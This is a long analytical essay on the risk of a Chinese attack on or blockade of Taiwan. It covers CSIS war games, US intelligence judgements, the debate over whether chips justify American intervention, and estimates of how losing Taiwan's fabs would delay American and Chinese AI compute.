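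### The 2027 date and the intelligence assessment

The idea that China might attack by 2027 grew out of American warnings. In March 2021 Admiral Phil Davidson, then the American commander in the Indo-Pacific, told the Senate that China might try to take Taiwan within six years. In February 2023 William Burns, then director of the CIA, said Xi had instructed the army to be ready to invade by 2027, the army's centenary. According to Gulf Daily News, the Pentagon still believed late in 2025 that China was preparing to be able to win a fight for Taiwan by 2027.

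Admiral Scott Swift, a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, thinks the many people who took the readiness target as an invasion date put "undue focus" on 2027. He said in CSIS's *Report Launch* (2025) that he had been as worried about an attack on any day before then as about one in that year.

American intelligence agencies similarly judged in their March 2026 annual threat assessment that Chinese leaders "do not currently plan to execute an invasion of Taiwan in 2027" and have no fixed timeline for unification (Office of the Director of National Intelligence, 2026). They wrote that Beijing would rather achieve unification without force and that its officials consider a landing very risky, and more so if the United States intervened. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Intelligence*, a report for the Arms Control Association, says this contradicts the widespread interpretation of Burns's statement.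 The statement itself is consistent with the assessment, since an army can have orders to be ready by a certain date without any decision to fight then.

The agencies also listed factors Beijing would weigh in deciding whether to use force, including the army's readiness, Taiwan's actions and politics, and whether the United States would intervene. They mentioned semiconductors only among the consequences of a war, which might cut off American buyers' supply. This is probably the best single piece of evidence for the political and military view, because the agencies have sources that outside analysts lack. But they offered the factors as examples, so the list may not be complete.

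China experts quoted in The Washington Times (2026) called the assessment's judgement about 2027 faulty, and an analysis in The National Interest (2026) criticised the assessment for hedging on the most likely form of a Taiwan crisis. The second criticism matters because the assessment's firmest finding covers only an invasion in 2027. A government with no plan to invade that year could still plan a blockade for then, or decide to invade after a crisis.

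### The invasion war games

If Beijing's decision depends on military odds, war games are one of the few public ways to estimate them. *The First Battle of the Next War*, by Cancian and Heginbotham, describes a CSIS game set in 2026 and run 24 times under different assumptions. In most runs, American, Japanese and Taiwanese forces defeated the Chinese landing and Taiwan kept its autonomy, but all sides lost heavily.

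The table combines figures from Responsible Statecraft's *War with China over Taiwan won't end well for anyone* (2023), Asia Times and Radio Free Asia (2023). Responsible Statecraft takes its numbers from the game's base scenario and Asia Times from what it calls the most optimistic one, but both give identical Chinese losses, so they probably describe the same runs.

| Side | Combat aircraft lost | Ships lost | People | Source |
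|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 270 | 17 | About 3,200 killed | Responsible Statecraft; Radio Free Asia |
| United States and Japan together | 449 | 43, including two aircraft carriers | | Asia Times |
| Taiwan | Half its air force | 22 | 3,500 ground troops killed or wounded | Asia Times |
| China | 155 | 138 | About 10,000 killed and 30,000 captured | Radio Free Asia; Asia Times |

Most of the Chinese deaths happen at sea. Asia Times reports that 15,000 troops were lost in the crossing, and the designers assumed that half of them died. Another 7,000 were casualties ashore, a third of them killed, which brings the total to about 9,800 dead. The 30,000 prisoners are the survivors of the landing force, stranded after their supply ships sank. Cancian and Heginbotham add that a failed invasion might destabilise Communist Party rule, a risk that a leader worried about his legacy would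 have to take seriously.

To win, the defenders needed Taiwan's troops to contain the Chinese beachhead. They also needed American forces to join quickly, use their bases in Japan, and have enough long-range anti-ship missiles to sink the Chinese fleet from a distance. China won when Taiwan fought alone. The game therefore does not show that an invasion would fail without American intervention, and American policy deliberately leaves open whether the United States would intervene.

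American researchers chose the rules of the war games and assumed from the start that China had decided to attack, so the results cannot show what would lead it to do so. Xi's decision would depend on the odds his generals gave him, which might be better or worse than those in the games.

### The blockade war games

CSIS ran 26 more war games, on a Chinese blockade of Taiwan in 2028, and published the results in 2025. In most of them, the designers fixed in advance how far each side would escalate, from Chinese coast guards boarding merchant ships to attacks on the Chinese mainland and on American bases in Japan. In five free-play games, each side chose how far to escalate. Each turn represented a week, and a game usually covered 20 weeks. The designers worked out which ships were available, how many got through, and how much electricity Taiwan could produce with the supplies that arrived.

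Electricity was the weak point. If no supplies got through, Taiwan would run out of coal in the ninth week, though food would last much longer. It would then produce about 20 per cent of its normal electricity, enough only for emergency services. Chip production would have to stop by then, if not much earlier.

In one war game, China attacked shipping offshore while American and Taiwanese forces escorted convoys from Japan. Electricity production fell to 35 per cent of normal, then recovered before the 20 weeks ended. But the United States and Taiwan lost more than a hundred merchant ships each, along with hundreds of aircraft and dozens of warships, and Chinese military losses were comparable. If China bombed the power grid, Taiwan had great difficulty maintaining its electricity supply.

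Some of the free-play games ended in a negotiated way out and others in extreme violence. CSIS's *Lights Out?* concludes that a blockade would not be a "low-risk, low-cost option" for Beijing. Jennifer Kavanagh of the think tank Defense Priorities agreed at the report's launch that a blockade would use up a lot of Chinese military power for unclear gains. She also thought the United States would struggle to build a coalition against it, since other countries could send their ships by a longer route.

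The results of the two sets of war games give Beijing good reason to be cautious about any large use of force. They give it less reason for caution about a quarantine, the milder option of coast-guard inspections. Swift considered a quarantine the least dangerous military option, and more a policy problem than a military one.

### A war that has nothing to do with AI

*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a war over Taiwan could begin before either Washington or Beijing has taken AGI seriously. AI forecasting scenarios that include such a war usually make AI the cause. In one, China blockades the island as late as 2034, in response to American cyberattacks on its AI projects. But some forecasters now expect superintelligence only in the 2030s, and several reasons for war apply sooner. China's army is modernising quickly, its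 leaders may fear that slower growth and an ageing population will weaken the country later, and Xi is getting old.

The post quotes odds from Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events. In the first half of 2026 or earlier, Manifold's odds of an invasion of Taiwan were about 22 per cent by the end of 2027 and 37 per cent before 2030. The writer, who is not a China expert, thought the first figure was a bit high. Neither figure seems to include a blockade, and the odds of a more limited conflict were higher on other markets.

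Those odds are out of date but can be roughly adjusted. They imply a 78 per cent chance of no invasion by the end of 2027 and a 63 per cent chance of none before 2030, so the risk in 2028 and 2029 is about 10 per cent a year. Applying that rate from December 2026 gives a risk of about 11 per cent by the end of 2027 and 28 per cent before 2030. The first figure is half the original mainly because much of the period has passed without an invasion. Play-money markets are a rough guide to events years away, and the intelligence agencies' judgement suggests that the agencies would put the risk for 2027 even lower.

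The broad view that Beijing's decision depends on politics and military odds holds up well, because the causes of past crises over Taiwan had nothing to do with AI. The part about AGI is more dated, since Trump and Xi now discuss "super intelligence" at their summits, although Chinese experts still seem to expect gradual progress. A war could start for reasons unrelated to AI, but both governments would probably think about AI from its first day.

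### How a minor motive could still matter

Even if chips are a minor motive, they could affect when Beijing acts. A government that wants Taiwan by 2049 has more than 20 years to choose from, and unification would be worth about as much to it in 2028 as in 2033. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Chinese leaders value an attack at 60 in 2028 and 61 in 2033. A consideration that added only 2 to the value of attacking in 2028 would make the earlier date more attractive. Chips could favor an earlier attack, because it would damage American AI most while the United States still depends on Taiwan, or a later one, because it would hurt China less once China made more of its own chips.

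Swift pointed out that chips could also give Beijing a pretext for a quarantine, since it could accuse Taiwan of breaking Chinese law on making or exporting them. The intelligence agencies write that China threatens force partly to counter what it sees as an American attempt to use Taiwan to undermine China's rise. Chinese leaders could come to see American AI built on Taiwanese chips as part of that attempt.

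The most important connection may be through the military odds themselves. China's chance of a successful invasion is

chance of success = q × a + (1 − q) × b

where q is the chance that the United States fights, a is China's chance of winning if it does, and b is China's chance if it does not. Suppose that a is 10 per cent and b is 90 per cent, which is roughly the pattern in the CSIS games. If Beijing thinks there is an 80 per cent chance of American intervention, its odds of success are 26 per cent. If it thinks the chance is 40 per cent, they are 58 per cent.

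If Hsiao is right that AI has made Taiwan more valuable to Washington, AI may also have raised the probability that the United States would intervene in a war over the island. Even if Beijing cared nothing for TSMC, it would then have to consider how much Americans do. How much that should deter Beijing depends on whether the United States would really go to war over chips.

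## The view that chips are no reason for the United States to fight

Some Americans accept that losing Taiwan's chips would hurt their country but still oppose fighting for them. They argue that a war with China would do more harm than losing the chips and would probably not save them.

Only a minority in Washington holds this view. Foreign Affairs' *The Loneliest Island* (2026) describes a small number of experts and policymakers, some of them in the Trump administration, who want the United States to stay out of a war over Taiwan. In a series of five papers on Taiwan policy that Brookings (2026) published with RAND, four authors recommended ways to keep deterring China. Only Jennifer Kavanagh of Defense Priorities, a think tank that favours a smaller American military role abroad, did not.

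### The Defense Priorities case

Kavanagh's colleague Christopher McCallion (2022), in *Semiconductors Are Not a Reason to Defend Taiwan*, considers two fears about the chips. The first is that China could capture TSMC and overtake the United States. Like Pham and Scholten, he answers that foreign suppliers could stop the fabs from running. The second is that a blockade or a long war would cut off everyone's supply. He accepts that this would do great damage, but says a war with China would do far more.

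He takes the cost of a shortage from BCG and SIA, who estimate that a year without Taiwan's foundries would cost the world's electronics makers $490 billion in revenue. Replacing the foundries would take at least three years and $350 billion. He takes the cost of a war from a 2016 RAND estimate that a year of severe fighting would shrink the American economy by 5 to 10 per cent and the Chinese economy by 25 to 35 per cent. Based on 2022 GDP, the American loss would be roughly $1.3 trillion to $2.6 trillion.

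McCallion also argues that trying harder to deter China could start the war. New American forces would take years to arrive, and Beijing might attack before they did. He would rather lower tensions, uphold the One China policy and use the time to build fabs in the United States and allied countries. Part of his pessimism is out of date. He wrote that the United States tended to lose its war games over Taiwan, but in the later CSIS games the defenders usually won.

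Kavanagh makes a more recent case in Brookings' *A strategy for staying out*. She says losing Taiwan's chips would be a serious blow, but expects the United States to recover faster than China because it owns the design software and much of the intellectual property. She wants Washington to rule out sending forces to defend Taiwan but keep selling it arms. American troops would leave Taiwan, and most would leave Okinawa, so that a Chinese attack would be less likely to hit them. The United States would also stockpile older chips as a fallback.

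She expects China's own need for TSMC, the "silicon shield," to delay an attack for some years while American fabs open, and her plan depends on that delay. McCallion considers the shield a poor deterrent, and export controls have weakened it since he wrote.

Michael Swaine of the Quincy Institute, another think tank that favours restraint, concludes that Taiwan is an important but not a "vital" interest of the United States. Swaine (2025) defines a vital interest as one so essential to American security and well-being that it justifies war even with another major power. In the Quincy Institute's *Taiwan*, he adds that copying the island's chip capacity in the West would be far cheaper than fighting for it.

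### Goldstein's "silicon trap"

Lyle Goldstein, also of Defense Priorities, worries that TSMC's investment in the United States will make war more likely. In *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*, Goldstein (2026) welcomes the company's plan to spend $250 billion on ten American plants. But he thinks the investment could give the United States a sizeable economic interest in protecting Taiwan, and may come to look like "a large bribe" for military protection. Political scientists use the term entrapment for the danger that a country's ties to another will draw it into a war over interests it does not fully share.

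The Stimson Center describes the same effect approvingly, saying that deeper ties between American and Taiwanese companies could reinforce the silicon shield. Neither Goldstein nor the Stimson Center has shown that the investment would change a president's decision. It could also make the United States less likely to fight, because plants in Arizona would be safe either way and would reduce its need for plants in Taiwan. Goldstein's fear is most plausible while the Arizona plants still depend on Taiwanese engineers and packaging.

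The United States could also enter the war for reasons that have nothing to do with TSMC. In *The American Case for Taiwan* (2024), Michael Cunningham of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, argues that neutrality might not be possible. He points out that tens of thousands of Americans live on the island, that China might strike American bases in Japan first, and that Japan or the Philippines, both American treaty allies, could join the fighting. He compares the likely public anger to the reaction in 1915 after a German submarine sank the liner Lusitania and killed 128 Americans.

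That comparison is weaker than it looks, because the United States did not enter the First World War for almost two more years. The risk to the bases is harder to dismiss. Kavanagh agrees that a Chinese strike on them could draw the United States into the war, which is why she wants to move the troops. But she would keep the alliances with Japan and the Philippines, and an attack on either country could still do the same.

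### What else the United States would lose with Taiwan

Most people who want the United States to defend Taiwan have reasons besides chips. Collins and Erickson argue that the annexation of Taiwan would harm Americans in four main ways, whether or not American forces had fought.

Annexation could cause a severe chip shortage or let Beijing use the chip supply as a threat. China could also make access to Asian markets depend on accepting its dominance. American allies would lose confidence in Washington, and Japan and South Korea might then seek nuclear weapons. In their worst case, proliferation and competition among existing nuclear powers would add dozens of warheads to the world's stockpiles each year. They think annexation would intensify US-China rivalry, so staying out would only postpone a confrontation.

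Cunningham also argues from American security and prosperity. He writes that Taiwan's democracy alone would probably not justify the risk of war, but that its location and industry do. Taiwan lies in the first island chain, which runs from Japan to maritime Southeast Asia and limits the Chinese navy's access to the Pacific. According to a Chinese military handbook he cites, 90 per cent of Japan's oil imports pass through the waters around Taiwan. The handbook also describes using blockades after unification to cause famine in Japan.

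Taiwan's industry also makes much more than chips. Cunningham notes that Taiwanese companies make circuit boards, camera lenses and other parts, and assemble most of the world's iPhones. New American fabs would not replace these suppliers.

Kavanagh and Swaine think people exaggerate Taiwan's military value. Kavanagh accepts that Chinese bases there would extend the range of China's missiles and radars and help its submarines, but only marginally, because China will soon have better submarines and satellites anyway. She argues that ships could sail east of Taiwan if China closed the strait, and she expects Japan and South Korea to arm themselves rather than submit to Beijing. Swaine points out that the US government's view has changed repeatedly. The government was ready to let the Communists take Taiwan in the late 1940s, treated the island as strategically important after the Korean War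 began, and withdrew its forces when it recognised Beijing.

Events in Japan have weakened Swaine's argument about alliances since he wrote. He argued that Washington would be more likely to see Taiwan as worth fighting for if Japan's government consistently treated the island as critical to its own security. Later in 2025, Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, said that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could be a "survival-threatening situation" for Japan, according to The Straits Times' *The chips chokehold that could end the AI investment boom*. Under Japanese law, such a situation would allow the country to use its armed forces.

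Much of this debate depends on what China would do after gaining Taiwan. Graefrath (2026), in *Accommodation*, argues that concessions to a rival work best when the issue matters far more to the rival than to the state making them and the rival's aims are limited, and that Taiwan meets both conditions. Collins and Erickson see Taiwan as a step towards Chinese domination of Asia. China also has territorial disputes with Japan and the Philippines, but these concern small islands and waters and are poor evidence that it plans to conquer its neighbours.

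### The costs each side cites

McCallion's comparison is flawed because the $490 billion covers only the lost revenue of electronics makers, while RAND's figure covers the whole American economy. According to Jacobs, in *Washington tells Silicon Valley the Taiwan chip risk is no longer theoretical*, a 2022 Semiconductor Industry Association report forecast that losing Taiwan's chips would cut American output by 11 per cent, more than RAND's estimate for a year of war. However, the association's members benefit from subsidies for American fabs.

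Bloomberg Economics more recently estimated that a war between the United States and China would cost the United States 6.6 per cent of GDP in the first year, 吳 (2026) reports in *若台海開戰「全球恐蒸發10.6兆美元」 彭博報告揭各國逃不掉*. A blockade would cost it more than 3 per cent, according to Lissner and Rapp-Hooper in *A Recipe for Disaster in Taiwan*.

| What would happen | Claimed cost | Source | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|---|
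| A year without Taiwan's foundries | $490 billion in electronics revenue worldwide | McCallion | Industry estimate |
| Loss of Taiwan's chips | 11% of US output | Jacobs | Industry estimate |
| A year of severe US-China war | 5 to 10% of US GDP | McCallion | RAND estimate from 2016 |
| First year of a US-China war | 6.6% of US GDP | 吳 | Economic model |
| Blockade, over a year | More than 3% of US GDP | Lissner and Rapp-Hooper | Economic model |
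| Blockade | Over $2 trillion worldwide | Cunningham | Rhodium Group's "conservative" estimate |
| Chip disruption after annexation | As bad as the Second World War, or worse | Collins and Erickson | The authors' comparison |

Officials often assert large losses without giving a calculation. Raymond Greene, head of the American Institute in Taiwan, Washington's unofficial embassy, said in September that a conflict could cost more than the Second World War, according to Focus Taiwan's *Economic impact of Taiwan Strait conflict could exceed WWII's* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in January that losing Taiwan's chip capacity would be "an economic apocalypse".

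Cunningham warns that all such figures are only estimates, but he carelessly predicts that losses from a likely war would be "several orders of magnitude" above Rhodium's $2 trillion. Even two orders of magnitude would be $200 trillion, more than the world produces in a year.

The models also leave out much of the harm a war would do. Bloomberg counts disrupted chip supplies, lost trade and financial shocks, but not deaths or the risk of nuclear war. Kavanagh expects each side to lose tens or hundreds of thousands of lives. The CSIS base scenario has a much lower American death toll, but it covers only the first three weeks.

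### Whether American promises deter China

McCallion asks how people who consider a chip shortage unbearable can be willing to fight a far costlier war. The usual answer is that a threat to fight can be worth making if it prevents the attack. Suppose that the chance of an attack is *d* if the United States promises to fight and *n* if it promises to stay out. *W* is the cost to the United States of a war it joins, and *N* is the cost of one it avoids, including the lost chips. Staying out is the cheaper policy if

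n × N < d × W, or equivalently n ÷ d < W ÷ N

Bloomberg estimates that a war would cost about twice as much as a blockade. If those figures represent the cost of an attack with and without US intervention, staying out would be cheaper unless it roughly doubled the chance of an attack. If the chip shortage alone cost 11 per cent of output and the fighting added RAND's 5 to 10 per cent, intervening would cost about 1.5 to 1.9 times as much as staying out.

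These are rough illustrations. An invasion that the United States stayed out of would probably cost it more than a blockade, which would lower the ratio, as would weakened alliances. American deaths and the nuclear risk would raise the ratio, perhaps by a lot.

The argument therefore depends on how much an American promise changes Beijing's behaviour, which nobody has measured. McCallion thinks that stronger promises could lead China to attack before it loses its chance. But according to the Taipei Times, Yun Sun of the Stimson Center says that fear of American intervention has long held China back, so signs of American indifference could persuade Beijing that its chance has come. Swaine thinks that China would be less likely to attack if Washington ruled out defending Taiwan. Kavanagh says it is hard to know whether her policy would make war more or less likely, and admits that it might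 prompt China to attack or Taiwan to seek nuclear weapons.

Kharis Templeman argues for keeping some ambiguity in Brookings' *Thinking through America's baseline priorities on Taiwan*. He thinks a formal guarantee would convince Beijing that unification was impossible and could provoke an attack, while a promise not to fight would destroy morale in Taiwan. Surveys support the second point, as Taiwanese people who expect American help are far more willing to make sacrifices for defence. But the threat to fight must still be believable, and Beijing has reason to doubt it if fighting would do Americans more harm than it prevented.

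### Whether staying out would keep the chips flowing

If China invaded Taiwan, the United States probably could not save the chip supply by staying out. Many military targets in Taiwan are close to industrial centres, so even precise strikes would probably damage the fabs, according to World Journal's *台海若戰 全球經損逾10兆美元 彭博：衝突數月 台灣經濟重創40%*. Bloomberg's economists also think Taiwan's resistance might collapse quickly without American help, and that American intervention would prolong the war. A shorter war might do less damage, but Beijing would then control any surviving fabs, which would still need foreign supplies.

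Fighting could save the chip supply only if the fabs were still intact, so the case against fighting for chips is stronger in an invasion than in a blockade.

Chip exports would be most likely to continue if Taiwan agreed to unification without a war. Kavanagh would accept that outcome. Templeman objects that unification would give Beijing the kind of leverage over chip buyers that Collins and Erickson fear, while Swaine replies that Western suppliers could stop the fabs in return. American companies could probably still buy chips, at least while relations were good.

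### What happens if Washington says chips are the reason

American officials already talk about Taiwan largely in terms of chips, as Bessent did. The 2025 National Security Strategy is more cautious. It mentions Taiwan's dominance in semiconductors but attributes the island's importance "mostly" to its location.

If the United States openly based its commitment to Taiwan on chips, the commitment would seem temporary in Taipei. Each new fab in Arizona would weaken the American reason to defend the island, and Taiwanese people could conclude that they were helping to end their own protection. The Stimson Center writes that American talk of taking Taiwan's chip industry and then abandoning the island already unsettles its people. Such talk undermines pro-American politicians in all parties and helps those who say the United States cannot be trusted.

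The same statement could make an American defence of Taiwan more believable to Beijing for now. Templeman thinks close economic ties, especially in chips, help show that the American interest is real. But Beijing might decide to wait until the United States no longer needs the island, which would suit Kavanagh, who wants more time.

A more serious problem with fighting over chips is that it conflicts with the One China policy, under which Washington accepts any peaceful settlement that both sides agree to. If the United States defended Taiwan mainly to keep its fabs out of Chinese hands, it would have to oppose peaceful unification too. Swaine argues that such a policy would probably end Beijing's commitment to seeking a peaceful solution and lead to a war that destroyed the fabs.

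## How far losing Taiwan's chips would set back each side

A blockade of Taiwan and a missile attack on its fabs would both stop chip exports within hours. They differ mainly in how long the loss would last. Customers could receive chips again within months after a short blockade, whereas replacing destroyed fabs would take years.

### Blockade and destruction

Most advanced chips leave Taiwan by air, so closing the airspace would hurt foreign buyers before the fabs lost a day's production. Finished chips would pile up on the island. The fabs would stop later, probably for lack of electricity.

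In a blockade, Taiwan would run out of natural gas first. It uses gas for nearly half of its electricity, stores only about 11 days' supply, and closed its last nuclear reactor in May 2025. In the CSIS blockade games, Taiwan could generate only about a fifth of its normal electricity once coal had run out too. TSMC uses roughly a tenth of the normal total, so keeping its fabs running would take about half of what was left. The government would probably cut power to the fabs well before then, since there would be little point in making chips that could not be exported.

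A fab that stops loses more than the output of the days it stands idle. A leading-edge wafer takes about three months to make, and a sudden power cut can ruin wafers that are partly finished. When a winter storm cut power to Samsung's plant in Austin, Texas, in February 2021, the plant took more than a month to return to normal. A fab stopped by a three-month blockade could therefore lose four or five months of output, or more if machines broke down and spare parts were slow to arrive.

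Buyers have few chips in reserve. A US Commerce Department survey found that the median chip buyer's inventory fell from 40 days' supply in 2019 to less than five in 2021, during the pandemic shortage. Many companies have rebuilt their stocks since, but AI chips are scarce. According to Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in January 2026 that cloud companies had told him their bottleneck was silicon from TSMC, not power. AI companies have some chips that have arrived but are not yet running in a data centre, and these could keep American compute growing for a few months after exports stopped.

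If the fabs were destroyed, other companies would have to build new ones. Wei said that a fab takes two to three years to build, and that the $52 billion to $56 billion TSMC planned to spend in 2026 would add almost nothing to supply that year and only a little in 2027. TSMC was planning in peacetime, with its own engineers and suppliers close by. Anyone replacing its fabs after a war would need EUV machines, and ASML sold only 44 of them in 2024. Samsung and Intel already make 2-nanometre devices, but getting a chip design to work on another company's process can take years.

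Estimates of the recovery time vary widely. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* cites one report that estimates other firms would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC, and a discussion that predicts microprocessor output at "early 2000s levels for perhaps 15 years". The short estimate covers matching TSMC's technology, not replacing its volume. The long one dates from 2022, before TSMC made leading-edge chips abroad, and assumes that the world would also have to replace Taiwan's many specialist suppliers and retrain a workforce. Three to six years to recover most of the lost AI chip supply seems more plausible than either, though this is a judgement, not a calculation.

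### New chips and the chips already installed

Losing Taiwan would stop only new supply, and the chips already in American data centres would keep working. This protects the United States less than one might expect, because the stock is growing so quickly that the large majority of it shipped in the last two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*.

A simple formula shows the effect. Call today's compute 1, and suppose that it normally grows by a factor g each year. After t years it would be g^t, of which g^t − 1 is new. If an attack removes a share f of the new supply, what remains is

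compute after t years = 1 + (1 − f) × (g^t − 1)

Suppose US compute would normally triple each year and the attack removes 80 per cent of new supply. After two years the United States would have 1 + 0.2 × 8 = 2.6 times today's compute, instead of nine times. Without the attack it would have reached 2.6 times after about 0.9 years, so it would be about 1.1 years behind schedule.

Compute has grown a little more slowly since it last tripled. Epoch AI's *AI chip production* put the growth of total capacity at about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the total tripled in 2025. Epoch AI's latest figure, from October 2026, shows the capacity added each quarter growing about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If additions keep growing at a steady rate, total capacity will eventually grow at the same rate. With g = 2.5, the United States would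 have 2.05 times today's compute after two years instead of 6.25 times, a setback of 1.2 years.

| Share of new supply lost | Compute after two years (6.25 without an attack) | Delay after two years | Largest delay if the loss continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.6 | 0.6 years | 0.8 years |
| 80% | 2.05 | 1.2 years | 1.8 years |
| 95% | 1.3 | 1.7 years | 3.3 years |

The figures in the last column approach a limit because nearly all compute is new after a few years. A country that gets a fifth of the normal additions then has about a fifth of the normal total, which puts it 1.8 years behind if compute normally grows 2.5-fold a year. This assumes that the surviving fabs expand as fast as the whole industry did before. They might expand faster, since governments and chip buyers would be paying them to do so, or slower if they could not get parts.

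Stratechery notes that even chips from TSMC's Arizona fab have to go back to Taiwan for packaging and testing, so 80 per cent is probably too low for the first year or two. The 95 per cent row is closer for that period, and the 80 per cent row becomes a better fit once other packaging plants have opened.

A temporary blockade would do much less harm. If it stopped all new chips for six months and supply then returned to its old path, the United States would be about three and a half months behind after one year and only about five weeks behind after two, because later production would soon far exceed the lost half-year of chips. If the blockade also delayed new fabs by six months, the United States would remain close to six months behind.

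The formula also leaves out chip retirements. Epoch AI omits them from its totals because they hardly matter while the total is growing so fast, but they would matter if new supply stopped. Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between the release of a leading AI chip and the last frontier model trained on it. Companies replace old chips mostly because newer ones do more work for the same money and power, so in a shortage they would keep old chips longer.

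### A model of attacks on AI compute

The most detailed public attempt to estimate the delay from losing chips is a quantitative model that its creator published on an AI forum. It calculates how long a rival could delay a country's progress towards superintelligence by destroying its data centres, its chip supply or both.

The model sets a target for "effective compute", which counts both the number of chips and how efficiently software uses them. It takes the growth of the world's chip supply from AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, which projected that total AI compute would grow 2.25-fold a year until the end of 2027. China's share starts at about 14 per cent and falls to 9 per cent by the time of the attack, assuming Washington will have closed some of China's routes to American chips. A separate component estimates how quickly software improves, which depends partly on how much compute researchers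 have. The model then removes chips and measures how much later the country reaches the target.

Destroying 50 to 90 per cent of the chips in existing data centres had surprisingly little effect, because the next few years' deliveries soon replaced them. Destroying the leading-edge fabs and packaging plants produced a peak delay nearly ten times as long. Destroying the plants works best years before superintelligence, when most of the necessary chips do not yet exist, and does little shortly before it. Attacking data centres and fabs together made the delay fade more slowly but did not make its peak much longer. The longest delays came from also destroying 90 per cent of new compute every month, indefinitely.

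The creator estimates that attacks on compute would delay a country by roughly one to five years. Attacks in the last year before superintelligence delayed it by no more than three years in any scenario. Losing Taiwan is most like the attack on fabs alone, which needs no strike on American soil.

The model's most important result for Taiwan is that the attacked country can almost cancel the delay from the combined attack by pooling its surviving chips. In the model, the government gives its leading AI company nine-tenths of the country's remaining compute and of later deliveries, and the company uses all of it for research. Before the attack, the company spent 37 per cent of its most advanced compute on serving customers. If the attacker hits only the supply chain, pooling can leave the company with more compute than it would have had in peacetime, so a Chinese blockade of Taiwan could speed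 up the American project it was meant to slow.

The earlier formula shows why. Suppose that the leading company has a tenth of American compute. With no attack, it would have 0.625 times today's American total after two years. If the country lost 80 per cent of new supply, American compute would be 2.05 times today's total, and the company would need only 30 per cent of it to match what it would have had without the attack. With 90 per cent of American compute, it would have three times as much. Epoch AI finds that most of the world's AI compute is outside the frontier labs, so there is plenty to pool.

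To pool chips, the government would have to seize or rent them from some of the world's richest companies, and hospitals, banks and software firms would lose AI services they now rely on. Combining chips in scattered data centres for a single training run is also hard, though separate experiments could run wherever the chips were.

The model depends on several assumptions that make the victim look resilient. The victim's government keeps racing and pays to rebuild on schedule, even though investors and insurers would be reluctant to back facilities that could be attacked. The attacker destroys only compute, leaving power stations and researchers unharmed. Progress speeds up as AI takes over AI research, so software makes up for missing chips. If that speedup is weaker than the model assumes, a chip shortage would cause a longer delay. The model also leaves out the wider war, in which the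 American government might give missiles priority over training runs. It is the work of one researcher with some outside advice, so its one-to-five-year range is more useful as a guide to the scale of the delay than as a forecast.

### How much compute matters

Progress in AI comes from better algorithms, data and training methods as well as from chips. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* estimates that these improvements cut the training compute needed to reach a given capability about sixfold each year. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress had dominated recent growth in model capabilities. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations.

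Training a model with 10^26 operations would take only a small share of the computing power already installed in the United States. An Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, can do about 10^15 operations a second at the precision common in training. At an average of 40 per cent of that speed, about 30,000 H100s could do 10^26 operations in 100 days. The United States has the equivalent of many millions of H100s, so losing Taiwan's chips would not stop American companies from training models of this size.

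Losing Taiwan's chips would still slow AI labs, because they use compute for more than final training runs. Researchers run many smaller experiments to find better algorithms, and companies need chips to serve the customers whose payments fund the research. Kaplan called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The six-fold annual gain in efficiency therefore came partly from the growing supply of chips, and it might not continue without them.

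The length of the delay depends on whether a chip shortage also slows algorithmic progress. If chips grow 2.5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency six-fold, effective compute grows 15-fold a year. An attack that removed 80 per cent of new chips would leave the United States with a third of its expected compute after two years. That would set the country back about five months if algorithms kept improving as before. If the shortage halved the pace of algorithmic progress, so that two years brought one year's usual gain, the delay would be about 13 months.

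Both figures are for frontier research. A shortage would probably do more harm to businesses that want to run AI all day for millions of people. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for raw computing power, largely because newer chips are better suited to the work. Companies would lose access to those newer chips in a shortage.

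### What China would lose

China depends on Taiwan's chips in several ways, and a war would affect some more than others. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese organisations can use about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. An H100-equivalent is hardware with the same peak arithmetic speed as one H100. ChinaTalk counted chips to reach this figure, and a separate estimate based on what Chinese companies would need to train and run their models came to nearly the same number.

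| Source of China's compute | H100-equivalents | 90% range | What a war would probably do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented or run abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million | Cut off most of it quickly |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | Leave the chips running and production going |
| Bought legally from American firms | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | Leave the chips running but end imports |
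| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1.3 million | Leave the chips running but make smuggling much harder |

The row for smuggled chips is among the most uncertain. Epoch AI's median estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, about a third of China's compute. Its range is 290,000 to 1.6 million, so the two estimates overlap. Part of the trade probably goes through Malaysia. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion in server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion in server exports to China.

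The rented chips are the biggest loss, at 36 per cent of the total. Cutting China off from them would need cooperation from host governments and cloud companies in South-East Asia. American firms own or supply many of these data centres, and Washington would have strong leverage over the rest through parts and software. Chinese companies would keep about 1.8 million H100-equivalents at home.

American companies would meanwhile keep nearly all their compute. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that 72 per cent of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. ChinaTalk gives a world total of about 20 million H100-equivalents, so about 14 million would be in the United States. On those figures, America has about five times China's compute now, counting what China rents, and would have about eight times as much as soon as the rentals stopped. The 16-fold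 ratio quoted for the leading labs is higher because it compares labs rather than countries.

What happened next would depend on how quickly China could make its own chips. The table below illustrates this for two years after an attack, starting from ChinaTalk's and Epoch AI's figures. In the faster case, Chinese production grows 2.5-fold a year, as world production has. In the slower case, it stays at its recent level of about 540,000 H100-equivalents a year.

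| Share of American supply lost | Chinese production | United States, millions of H100-equivalents | China, millions | American advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | Grows 2.5-fold a year | 29.5 | 6.6 | 4.5 times |
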